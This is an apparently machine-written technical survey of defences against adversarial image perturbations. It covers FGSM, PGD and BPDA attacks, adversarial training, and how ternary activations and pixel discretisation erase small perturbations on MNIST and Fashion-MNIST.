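# Quantised and Ternary Activations as a Defence against ℓ∞-Bounded Adversarial Perturbations

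## Adversarial perturbations, quantised activations and two kinds of robustness claim

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a trained neural network give a wrong answer. In image classification, the change can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a network that labels the original correctly may misclassify the altered copy with high confidence. One family of defences rounds the outputs of a network's neurons to a few fixed levels, in the hope that the rounding will remove the effect of a small change to the image. Engineers first built networks with such quantised activations to save memory and energy. Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) believed that their paper, *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, was the first to use them as a defence against adversarial attacks.

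### The attack budget

A classifier takes an image x, a list of N pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so N = 3,072 for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. Any limit on pixel changes applies to each value separately.

The attacker adds a perturbation e, another list of N numbers. The attack budget ε is the most by which any one value may change:

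‖e‖∞ = the largest |eᵢ| ≤ ε

Mathematicians call the set of images within ℓ∞ distance ε of x the ℓ∞ ball around x, although it is shaped like a box, because each value can vary independently over an interval of width 2ε. Within this limit, an attack can change any number of pixels, and it usually changes nearly all of them. It must also keep every value between 0 and 1, which it does by clipping, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

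Within the box the attacker looks for the perturbation that hurts most. Bakiskan, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Polarizing Front Ends for Robust CNNs*, write the problem in its usual form:

maximise L(θ, x + e, y) over all e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the true class and L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the true class. The assumed attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network and its defence in full.

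A reasonable budget depends on the images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST has the same format, with ten kinds of clothing instead of digits. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet used in benchmarks contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

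| Dataset | Usual budget ε | The same budget in steps of an 8-bit pixel |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 4 |

Bakiskan and colleagues use the budgets for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of defended networks, sets the budgets for CIFAR-10 (8/255) and ImageNet (4/255), on the principle that no change within the budget should alter what the picture shows. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses the CIFAR-10 budget, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses the ImageNet one. The MNIST budget can be far larger because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. Above 0.5, however, an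 attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the digit.

The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 budget, but MNIST is still much easier, so high robust accuracy on digits is weak evidence of robustness on photographs.

### One-step and many-step attacks

To search the box efficiently, an attack needs a direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, provides one. It is a list of N numbers, each of them the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises, and backpropagation (the procedure that also trains the network) computes the whole list by working backwards from the loss to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built a one-step attack on it, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

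e = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every input value moves by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within that budget could increase it more.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such faint changes matter mainly because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 per pixel, who moves each pixel in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For logistic regression, a model with a single weighted sum, FGSM is exactly the worst attack within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it with a budget of 0.25 on a logistic regression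 model that tells threes from sevens, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks bend, however, and one long step in a straight line can miss the worst point. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) their main attack. It takes many short steps and computes a fresh gradient after each:

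xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π puts it back at the edge of the box. The search starts from a random point in the box, and a thorough attacker restarts it many times and keeps the worst result. Bakiskan and colleagues also report a version without the random start, the basic iterative method (BIM). On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

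Madry et al. conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent (PGD). To support this, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. That evidence comes from networks with informative gradients, and rounding the activations makes gradients uninformative.

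### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly. Formally it seeks weights that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + e, y) ]

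where the average runs over the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM images, and had cut a network's error rate under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that one-step training gives no protection against PGD when the budget is large, because the network merely learns to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. Their own PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of untouched test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

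Those results date from 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% accuracy on untouched images and 75.28% under attack at the same budget. On untouched images, the 98 networks are still on average 7.6 points less accurate than conventionally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

Bakiskan and colleagues object to adversarial training for other reasons. They write that it makes training about ten times slower and does not show its designer how the network suppresses a perturbation, so experiments are the only way to check the defence. A defence that blocks the perturbation at a known place would be easier to reason about.

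### Neurons with a few output levels

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs,

a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

and passes it through an activation function f. Many neurons also add a constant to the sum, which has the same effect as moving the thresholds described below. The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns a when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Above zero, therefore, every change in the sum goes straight through to the next layer.

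A quantised activation is flat except for jumps at its thresholds. The binary activation of Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016), in *Quantized Neural Networks*, has one threshold, at 0: the output is +1 if a ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Some authors use 1 and 0 for the two levels instead. A ternary activation has thresholds at −c and +c:

f(a) = ½ sign(a − c) + ½ sign(a + c)

With c = 0.5, sums of −0.8, 0.1 and 0.6 give outputs of −1, 0 and +1. The pattern extends to any number of levels. A function with k thresholds c₁ < c₂ < … < cₖ has k + 1 levels:

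f(a) = ½ [sign(a − c₁) + sign(a − c₂) + … + sign(a − cₖ)]

Hardware papers count bits instead. An n-bit activation has 2ⁿ levels and 2ⁿ − 1 thresholds, so the fixed 2-bit activation used by Rakin and colleagues has four levels (−1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1) and three thresholds. Rakin and colleagues also tried learning the thresholds during adversarial training.

The rounding can happen inside the network, after one layer or after many. It can also happen in a front end, a layer or preprocessing stage that the image passes through before reaching the classifier.

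"Quantised network" is ambiguous, because a designer can round the weights, the activations or both. Hubara and colleagues choose the precision of each separately. Their version of AlexNet, an image network, combined 1-bit weights with 2-bit activations and classified 51% of ImageNet images correctly. The distinction matters for a defence because weights are fixed once training ends. Rounding them changes which sum a the neuron computes, but a still responds to every small change in x. Only rounding a can remove a small change, provided the change does not carry a across a threshold.

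### Flat steps and the attacker's gradient

The flat steps of a quantised activation may absorb a perturbation, but they also disable FGSM and PGD in their plain form. A step function has zero derivative between thresholds and no derivative at them. Backpropagation multiplies derivatives along each path from the loss to the pixels, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. If every path crosses a quantised layer, ∇ₓL is zero almost everywhere, its sign is also zero, and the attack leaves the image where it started. An evaluator who used only these attacks would record near-perfect robustness even if adversarial inputs lay all around the image. This is gradient masking, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced the overstated robustness of several defences from that year to it.

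Athalye and colleagues' remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), is a form of gradient substitution. The attack runs the real network, including its step function, on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it replaces the step function with a smooth function of similar shape or with the identity, f(a) = a, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usable, and the attack makes up for the errors with more iterations. They found that using the substitute on both passes made the attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another. Because the real network classifies the final image, any successful attack is also a genuine misclassification.

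People who train quantised networks face the same obstacle and get round it the same way. Hubara and colleagues let the gradient through unchanged where |a| ≤ 1 and block it elsewhere. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still uses this rule, known as the straight-through estimator. When Bakiskan and colleagues attacked their own front end, they tried several substitutes and found the identity function the most damaging. The identity is still a crude approximation to a staircase function, so an attack that uses it may fail because of the approximation.

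### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, so a single successful perturbation makes the image count as an error. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks of useful size, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers therefore estimate upper or lower bounds on it.

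Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under a chosen set of attacks. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack might break some of the remaining images. The measured figure can fall as the attacker makes more effort. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 random starts. To make such figures comparable, RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. It lists the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04%, compared with the published 45.8%.

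Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer. Where a proof fails, an adversarial input may exist, or the method may be too coarse to rule one out. For networks trained without certification in mind, the certified figure is often far below the true one.

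Suppose a network is tested on 100 images and misclassifies 40 of them under attack, so its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A certification method certifies 35 of the remaining images, giving a certified robust accuracy of 35%. The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 60%, because the other 25 images have been neither misclassified under attack nor certified as robust. A stronger attack would lower the upper bound, and a tighter certification method would raise the lower bound.

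The upper figure needs particular care for quantised defences. Croce and colleagues exclude networks with zero gradients, such as those that quantise their inputs, from their leaderboard because standard attacks fail on them and a tailored attack with gradient substitution is hard to standardise. They added that they knew of no competitive defence based solely on zero gradients. Published scores for quantised defences therefore mostly come from attacks that the defences' designers configured.

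## How a threshold can erase a perturbation

Whether rounding hides a change to the image depends on how far an attacker can shift a neuron's weighted sum and how far the clean sum is from the nearest threshold.

### The largest shift an attacker can cause

Take a neuron with weights w and clean sum a = w·x. On the perturbed image the sum becomes w·x + w·e, so the attacker's shift is w·e. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, limits it:

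|w·e| ≤ |w₁||e₁| + |w₂||e₂| + … + |w_N||e_N| ≤ ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_N|) = ε‖w‖₁

The first inequality holds because terms of opposite sign partly cancel, and the second because no |eᵢ| exceeds ε. The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

An attacker who knows the weights can reach this limit by choosing e = ε·sign(w). Every product wᵢeᵢ then equals ε|wᵢ|, so the sum rises by ε‖w‖₁. Reversing the sign of every eᵢ lowers the sum by the same amount.

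For example, let the weights be 2, −1 and 1 and the pixel values 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The clean sum is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.8, and ‖w‖₁ = 4. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 raises the first and third pixels and lowers the second, each by 0.1. The new sum is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.2, a shift of 0.4, or 0.1 × ‖w‖₁.

Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, show that if the weights are random numbers of a fixed typical size, ‖w‖₁ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. To compare neurons of different sizes, it therefore helps to divide the sum by ‖w‖₁, which gives the normalised activation:

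z = a / ‖w‖₁

An attacker can move z by at most ε, regardless of the weights or the number of input pixels. In the example, z goes from 0.45 to 0.55. The division lets a designer express thresholds, gaps and the attack budget in the same units. It gives no protection by itself, because it shrinks the useful signal by the same factor as the perturbation.

### Why silencing weak neurons is not enough

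One way to use the bound is to ignore any sum that a perturbation could have produced on its own:

f(a) = 0 if |a| ≤ ε‖w‖₁, and f(a) = a otherwise

A neuron with a clean sum of zero then stays at zero under every perturbation within the budget. Bakiskan and colleagues point out that neurons with large clean sums remain exposed, because the perturbation is added to the signal. If the budget is 0.1 and a neuron has z = 0.6, the attacker can move z anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. All of these values are above the cutoff of 0.1, so the whole shift reaches the next layer.

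A perturbation can also change a weak neuron's output. A clean z of 0.05 can rise to 0.15, which is above the cutoff, so the output jumps from 0 to 0.15. Protecting every clean activation up to size s requires raising the cutoff to s + ε, which discards more of the signal and still leaves the strong neurons unprotected.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues had built a defence on a related principle. Their front end writes the image as a combination of N fixed patterns, keeps the K patterns with the largest coefficients and sets the other coefficients to zero. If K patterns describe the clean image exactly, and the smallest of their coefficients is more than 2ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of any of the N patterns, then no perturbation within the ℓ∞ bound can change which patterns the front end keeps. The classifier then receives the clean image plus the part of the perturbation that lies along those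 K patterns.

For a linear classifier with random weights, this reduces the attacker's shift to roughly K/N of its original size if the attacker ignores the front end. An attacker who accounts for it does somewhat better, by aligning the perturbation with the part of w that survives the projection. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested both attacks on a linear classifier that separates a pair of MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.1 and K equal to 2% of N. The front end raised accuracy under attack from 0.25% to 98.37% against the attacker who ignored it, and to 95.37% against the one who accounted for it. Weakening a perturbation can therefore be enough for a simple classifier at a modest budget, but some of the perturbation still gets through, and later layers have to be robust to it.

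### Clusters with gaps between them

Rounding both strong and weak activations would remove the perturbation from all of them if their clean values were far enough from the thresholds. Bakiskan and colleagues therefore look for a polarised distribution, in which a neuron's clean activations fall into clusters separated by empty gaps. Their Proposition 1 gives the condition under which rounding such activations removes the perturbation completely.

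Suppose a neuron's clean sums fall into L clusters, with neighbouring clusters more than 2ε‖w‖₁ apart. We place a threshold at the midpoint of each gap, c₁ < c₂ < … < c_{L−1}, and round the sum with the quantised activation f(a) = ½ Σ sign(a − cᵢ).

Then f(w·x + w·e) = f(w·x) for every clean image x and every perturbation e within the budget.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Each threshold is at the middle of a gap wider than 2ε‖w‖₁, so every clean sum is more than ε‖w‖₁ away from every threshold.
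2. By Hölder's inequality, the perturbation moves the sum by at most ε‖w‖₁. The perturbed sum is therefore on the same side of every threshold as the clean one.
3. None of the terms sign(a − cᵢ) changes, so their total does not change either.

Bakiskan and colleagues state the result for perturbations smaller than ε, but the argument also covers perturbations of exactly ε because the gap is strictly wider than 2ε‖w‖₁.

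In normalised units, the condition is that no clean z lies within ε of a threshold. Bakiskan and colleagues call the band of width 2ε around each threshold a danger zone. The attacker may be able to switch a neuron to a neighbouring level if its clean activation lies inside a danger zone.

### Measuring the gap from edge to edge

In the proposition, the separation between clusters must be the distance between their nearest edges, not their centres. Suppose the budget ε is 0.3 and a neuron has clusters centred at 0 and 1, each extending up to 0.4 either side of its centre within the range of z. The centres are 1 apart, which is more than 2ε = 0.6, but the gap between the clusters runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and is only 0.2 wide. A perturbation can therefore move a clean activation of 0.4 to 0.7, past the threshold at 0.5, and change the output.

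For two clusters with centres a distance D apart and the same half-width r, the edge-to-edge condition is

D − 2r > 2ε, or r < D/2 − ε

With D = 1 and ε = 0.3, each cluster may extend less than 0.2 from its centre.

The threshold also has to be halfway between the clusters' facing edges, which is not halfway between their centres if one cluster is wider than the other. If one cluster runs from −0.3 to 0.3 and the other from 0.95 to 1, again with a budget of 0.3, the gap is 0.65 wide, just over the 0.6 needed. A threshold in the middle of the gap, at 0.625, works because the lower cluster can rise only to 0.6 and the upper one can fall only to 0.65. With a threshold at 0.4875, halfway between the centres, the attacker could switch every activation between about 0.19 and 0.3.

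### The thresholds used for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Bakiskan and colleagues used ternary activations on z, with thresholds chosen separately for each dataset. Their settings leave these safe ranges:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Thresholds | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Danger zones | −0.8 to −0.2, and 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.4 to −0.2, and 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Safe for level 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
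| Safe for levels −1 and +1 | −0.8 or below, 0.8 or above | −0.4 or below, 0.4 or above |

An activation exactly on the edge of a safe range can just reach the threshold if the attacker uses the full budget, so the ranges in the table assume that the perturbation is strictly smaller than the budget.

The MNIST setting is much more demanding than the Fashion-MNIST one. For a neuron with only positive weights, z lies between 0 and 1, and the danger zone covers 60% of that range for MNIST, against 20% for Fashion-MNIST. The neuron's activation is likely to fall in the MNIST danger zone, between 0.2 and 0.8, unless nearly all its input pixels are bright or nearly all are dark.

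The pixel range also limits which levels a neuron can use safely. When every pixel is between 0 and 1, a neuron's largest possible sum is the total of its positive weights, and its smallest is the total of its negative weights. In normalised units, these extremes are always exactly 1 apart. To use both levels −1 and +1 safely on MNIST, a neuron would need activations reaching from −0.8 to 0.8, a distance of 1.6, so no neuron can do it. A neuron with mostly positive weights can use levels 0 and +1, and one with mostly negative weights can use −1 and 0. The three clusters can therefore appear only in the pooled activations of many neurons.

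On Fashion-MNIST the corresponding distance is 0.8, which does fit. A neuron can output all three levels if its positive weights make up between 40% and 60% of ‖w‖₁.

The same arithmetic limits the number of thresholds for any budget. If a neuron uses all its levels safely, each threshold takes up a band of width 2ε, and the bands cannot overlap or extend beyond the range of z. With k thresholds this means 2εk ≤ 1, so

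k ≤ 1/(2ε)

That allows one threshold at a budget of 0.3, five at 0.1 and fifteen at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Small budgets therefore permit fairly fine rounding. Whether real images leave those bands empty is an empirical question.

### An unchanged output can still be wrong

If every neuron in a front end meets the condition, the classifier behind it receives exactly the same input with and without the attack, so it gives the same answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier robust at an image if its answer is constant throughout the ball of allowed perturbations, and astute if that answer is also correct. Proposition 1 guarantees robustness but not astuteness, since an image that the network misclassifies before the attack remains misclassified. If every neuron meets the condition on every test image, the network's robust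 accuracy equals its clean accuracy. Both fall if rounding discards detail that the classifier needed.

An answer can also become wrong because the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether this happens within the usual MNIST budgets. They moved each of 100 random test images towards a similar image of a different digit, within the budget, and asked people to label the results. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.3, an automated method succeeded on 21% of the images and manual editing on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

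Tramèr and colleagues then tested the images made at 0.4 on a network certified to keep the original label on 87% of test images at that budget. The network agreed with the human labellers on 60% of the automated images but only 12% of the manual ones. A front end that erases every perturbation of size 0.3 would have the same fault. It would turn a 3 that someone had redrawn as a 5 back into the code for a 3, and this would count as a success under the formal guarantee. The usual justification for a budget, that no change within it alters what the picture shows, is therefore doubtful for MNIST at 0.3.

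### A network can survive without meeting the condition

The condition in Proposition 1 is sufficient for the network's answer to survive, but it is not necessary. It considers the worst perturbation for each neuron separately, although the attacker has to choose one perturbation for all of them. Take two neurons that read the same two pixels, one with weights 1 and 1 and the other with weights 1 and −1. The attacker shifts their normalised activations by

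(e₁ + e₂)/2 and (e₁ − e₂)/2

The sizes of these two shifts add up to the larger of |e₁| and |e₂|, so their total cannot exceed ε. If ε is 0.1 and each activation is 0.06 from its threshold, the attacker can switch either neuron but not both, since that would take a total shift of 0.12. A classifier that errs only when both neurons switch is therefore safe, even though both activations are in danger zones.

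Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use a condition of this less pessimistic kind for ReLU neurons. A neuron keeps its on or off state under a perturbation e if its clean sum is further than |w·e| from the switching point. Here e is the perturbation the attacker actually uses, which may be far from the worst one for that neuron.

The limits on pixel values also help the defender. Hölder's bound assumes that every pixel can move by the full budget in the harmful direction, but a pixel at 0 cannot go lower. If a neuron has only positive weights and every pixel in the image is exactly 0 or 1, the attacker can lower the sum only by changing the pixels at 1, which multiplies z by 1 − ε at worst. With a budget of 0.3, a clean activation of 0.75 falls to 0.525, still above the MNIST threshold of 0.5. No attack within the budget can switch this neuron, even though the proposition gives no guarantee because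 the danger zone reaches up to 0.8.

These allowances are hard to turn into a guarantee for a whole network, because that requires tracking how a single perturbation affects all the neurons at once. Checking each neuron against its danger zones takes less work, and a designer can do it before training the classifier.

### Leakage

Bakiskan and colleagues concede that perfect polarisation is not possible in practice. Some clean activations fall in danger zones, where an attacker can change the neuron's output level. They call this leakage and use it to explain why their front end gave less protection than adversarial training.

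When a perturbation pushes a quantised neuron across a threshold, the output jumps by a full level, regardless of the perturbation's size. If the neuron has a clean z of 0.499 and a threshold at 0.5, a shift of 0.002 raises its output from 0 to 1, a change 500 times as large as the shift. A ReLU neuron in its active range would pass on the same shift as 0.002. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise identifies neurons near a threshold as the main weakness of spiking networks, whose neurons send a pulse when an accumulated signal crosses a threshold.

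Rounding is thus a trade: it removes the perturbation from neurons outside the danger zones and enlarges it at neurons inside them. A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Let p be the share of activations in danger zones, and let neighbouring output levels be 1 apart, as in the ternary activation. If the attacker could do the worst to each neuron separately, the average change in output would be p with rounding and ε without it. Rounding lowers the average only if

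p < ε

For rounding to reduce the average change, fewer than 30% of the activations can be in danger zones at the MNIST budget, and fewer than 10% at the Fashion-MNIST budget. If we use the average squared change, which gives more weight to large jumps, the limit is ε², or 9% and 1%. Activations spread evenly between 0 and 1 around a single threshold at 0.5 would exceed these limits, because a fraction 2ε of them would be in the danger zone, and rounding would double the average change. Since one perturbation cannot be the worst for every neuron, these figures are a guide to how polarised the activations need to be for rounding to help, not a prediction of accuracy.

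*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) shows the trade-off in a trained network. Lin and colleagues attacked 128 CIFAR-10 test images with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and compared the clean and attacked activations after the first convolutional layer, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding brought the two sets of activations closer together at the smallest budgets but pushed them further apart above 3/255. They had not tried to polarise the activations in this network, so the result is not evidence against polarised front ends. It does show that rounding an ordinary layer can increase the error at the standard CIFAR-10 budget, even before later layers amplify it.

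### How much an exactly protected code can carry

A better training method might reduce leakage, but the data limit how much. A front end's code, C(x), is the full list of its output levels for input x. Exact erasure means that C(x + e) = C(x) for every perturbation e within the budget and every clean image x that the system might receive in use, including images outside the training set.

Suppose two possible inputs, x and x′, differ by at most 2ε in every pixel. Their midpoint m = (x + x′)/2 then differs from each of them by at most ε. Since m is a permitted perturbation of x, exact erasure requires C(m) = C(x). It is also a permitted perturbation of x′, so C(m) = C(x′). Hence

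C(x) = C(x′)

The attacker only has to be able to produce the midpoint, which need not be a natural image. This is always possible because the average of two valid images has pixel values between 0 and 1.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use the same midpoint to prove that if a classifier is robust at two points and gives them different class labels, the points must be more than 2ε apart. Their proof does not depend on the outputs being labels, so it also applies to a code.

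The argument extends from pairs to chains. If x₁ is within 2ε of x₂, x₂ is within 2ε of x₃, and so on up to xₙ, then all n inputs have the same code, even if x₁ and xₙ look nothing alike. The possible inputs therefore divide into groups, where two inputs belong to the same group if a chain of possible inputs connects them in steps of at most 2ε. An exactly protected code can carry no information about an input beyond which group it belongs to. This extension is an inference from the definitions, and Leino and colleagues do not state it.

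Some code reaches that limit. No image can be within ε of two inputs that are more than 2ε apart, so the sets of perturbed images around different groups never overlap. A function can therefore give each group its own code. But a front end with one layer of thresholds may be unable to compute that function, so the limit can be lower in practice.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of a robust feature that discards information. The data form two clusters, with points at most 4ε apart within a cluster and at least 10ε apart across clusters. Connecting every pair of points within 6ε of each other produces two separate networks, and the feature takes a different value on each. Moving every point by up to ε leaves each one in the same network, so the feature is perfectly robust, but it identifies only a point's cluster.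 Garg and colleagues note that a constant function is also trivially robust, so they require a useful feature to vary across the data.

If a code had to erase perturbations at every possible combination of pixel values, it would have to be constant. Any two images differ by at most 1 in each pixel, so one can fade the first into the second in steps of 2ε, and every image along the way would have to share the same code. At the CIFAR-10 budget this takes at most 16 steps. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the corresponding point that no classifier that gives more than one answer can be robust at every point. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the obstacle as a strip that has to separate any two regions with different answers. Exact erasure is possible only if clean inputs stay out of such strips.

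How restrictive this is depends on the images. If every pixel is 0 or 1, any two different images are at distance 1, so for budgets below 0.5 each image forms its own group. Rounding every pixel at 0.5 then removes the perturbation and keeps all the information. At the other extreme, a fixed camera might take a photograph every second from noon to midnight. Apart from sudden events, successive frames differ by only a few brightness steps, so a chain connects the noon image to the midnight one. An exactly protected code would have to be the same for both. If a front end gives them different codes, some clean frame along the chain has an activation in a danger zone.

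A classifier needs to preserve only the differences between classes, not every difference between images. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. It was 0.737 for MNIST, where the usual 2ε is 0.6, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where the usual 2ε is about 0.063. For SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the distance was 0.094 after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports 0.36 for 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, where 2ε is 0.2. No chain therefore crosses from one class to another in these samples. Yang and colleagues also prove that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both robust and correct at radius r.

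Yang and colleagues caution that their measurements cover only the images in the datasets, not the whole distribution behind them. The closest images of different digits were 0.737 apart in the full MNIST training set they measured, but 0.88 apart in a sample of 10,000 MNIST images, according to the source of the Fashion-MNIST distance. Larger samples tend to contain closer pairs, and a single pair within 2ε is enough to join two groups. For example, Tramèr and colleagues manually edited images of digits, keeping each within 0.3 of its original, and people saw a different digit in about a quarter of them. If a system might receive such an image as a genuine handwritten digit, no front end can erase every perturbation of size 0.3 and still tell that image from its original, because the two are less than 0.6 apart.

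## Which image data leave gaps wide enough for thresholds

The simplest neuron to round has a single pixel as its input. If its weight is 1, its normalised activation z is the pixel's value, and its danger zones are the ranges of brightness within ε of a threshold. How well thresholds protect it then depends only on how many clean pixels fall in those zones.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, study this case. Their front end replaces every pixel with the nearest value in a fixed list, the codebook, and passes the result to a classifier. The basic version, colour-depth reduction, spaces k levels evenly from 0 to 1 in each colour channel:

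T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With k = 2, values below 0.5 become 0 and the rest become 1. With k = 8 there are seven thresholds, 1/7 apart. Thermometer encoding, another defence of that time, rounds pixels in the same way but writes each level as a row of ones and zeros.

Chen and colleagues attacked this front end with gradient substitution. On the backward pass, their attack replaces T with an average of the levels, weighted towards those nearest the pixel's value. This average forms a smooth staircase with usable slopes.

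### Digits and clothes at two levels

Most MNIST pixels are black or nearly white, so few fall between 0.2 and 0.8, where a perturbation of 0.3 could change how they round. Chen and colleagues tested two-level rounding against 100-step attacks, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST. They rounded the inputs to classifiers that had been trained on unrounded images.

| Images and training | Clean, unrounded | Attacked, unrounded | Clean, two levels | Attacked, two levels |
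|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.40% | 92.72% | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 91.18% | 0.00% | 77.18% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 86.26% | 71.53% | 82.68% | 66.52% |

On MNIST, rounding alone raised an undefended classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%. The remaining loss of accuracy comes from grey pixels, typically at the edges of strokes, which the attacker can turn fully black or fully white. The adversarially trained classifier is robust to nearly all such changes.

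Images of clothes have far more shades of grey. Rounding them to two levels lowered the ordinary classifier's clean accuracy by 14 points and made the adversarially trained one less robust. When the two levels were instead chosen from the data with k-medoids, a clustering method that picks typical pixel values, the adversarially trained classifier scored 73.63% under attack, about two points higher than without rounding.

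### A model in which rounding pixels works

Chen and colleagues also prove that the defence works for an idealised kind of image. Each pixel starts as one of k true codewords, any two of which are at least Γ apart. Noise then moves the pixel by at most Γ/8, with larger shifts rarer than smaller ones. For colour images, a codeword is a triple of channel values, and the distance between two colours is the largest difference in any channel.

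The defender has to estimate the codewords from training images. The algorithm takes the most common pixel value as its first code, deletes the training pixels within distance r of it, and repeats this until it has k codes. If r = 2ν and Γ > 16ν, then with high probability every code is within ν of a different true codeword. The error ν depends on the noise and on the number of training pixels. With unlimited data it falls to σ√(ln k), where σ is the scale of the noise.

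Under these conditions, no perturbation with ε ≤ 5ν can change any pixel's code. Chen and colleagues omit the three-step proof, which they call straightforward.

1. A perturbed pixel differs from its true codeword by at most Γ/8 of noise and 5ν of attack. The estimated code is off by at most another ν, so the pixel is within Γ/8 + 6ν of its own code.
2. Since ν < Γ/16, that distance is less than Γ/8 + 3Γ/8 = Γ/2.
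3. Every other true codeword is at least Γ from the pixel's own. After allowing for the same noise, attack and code error, every other estimated code is at least 7Γ/8 − 6ν from the pixel, which is more than Γ/2.

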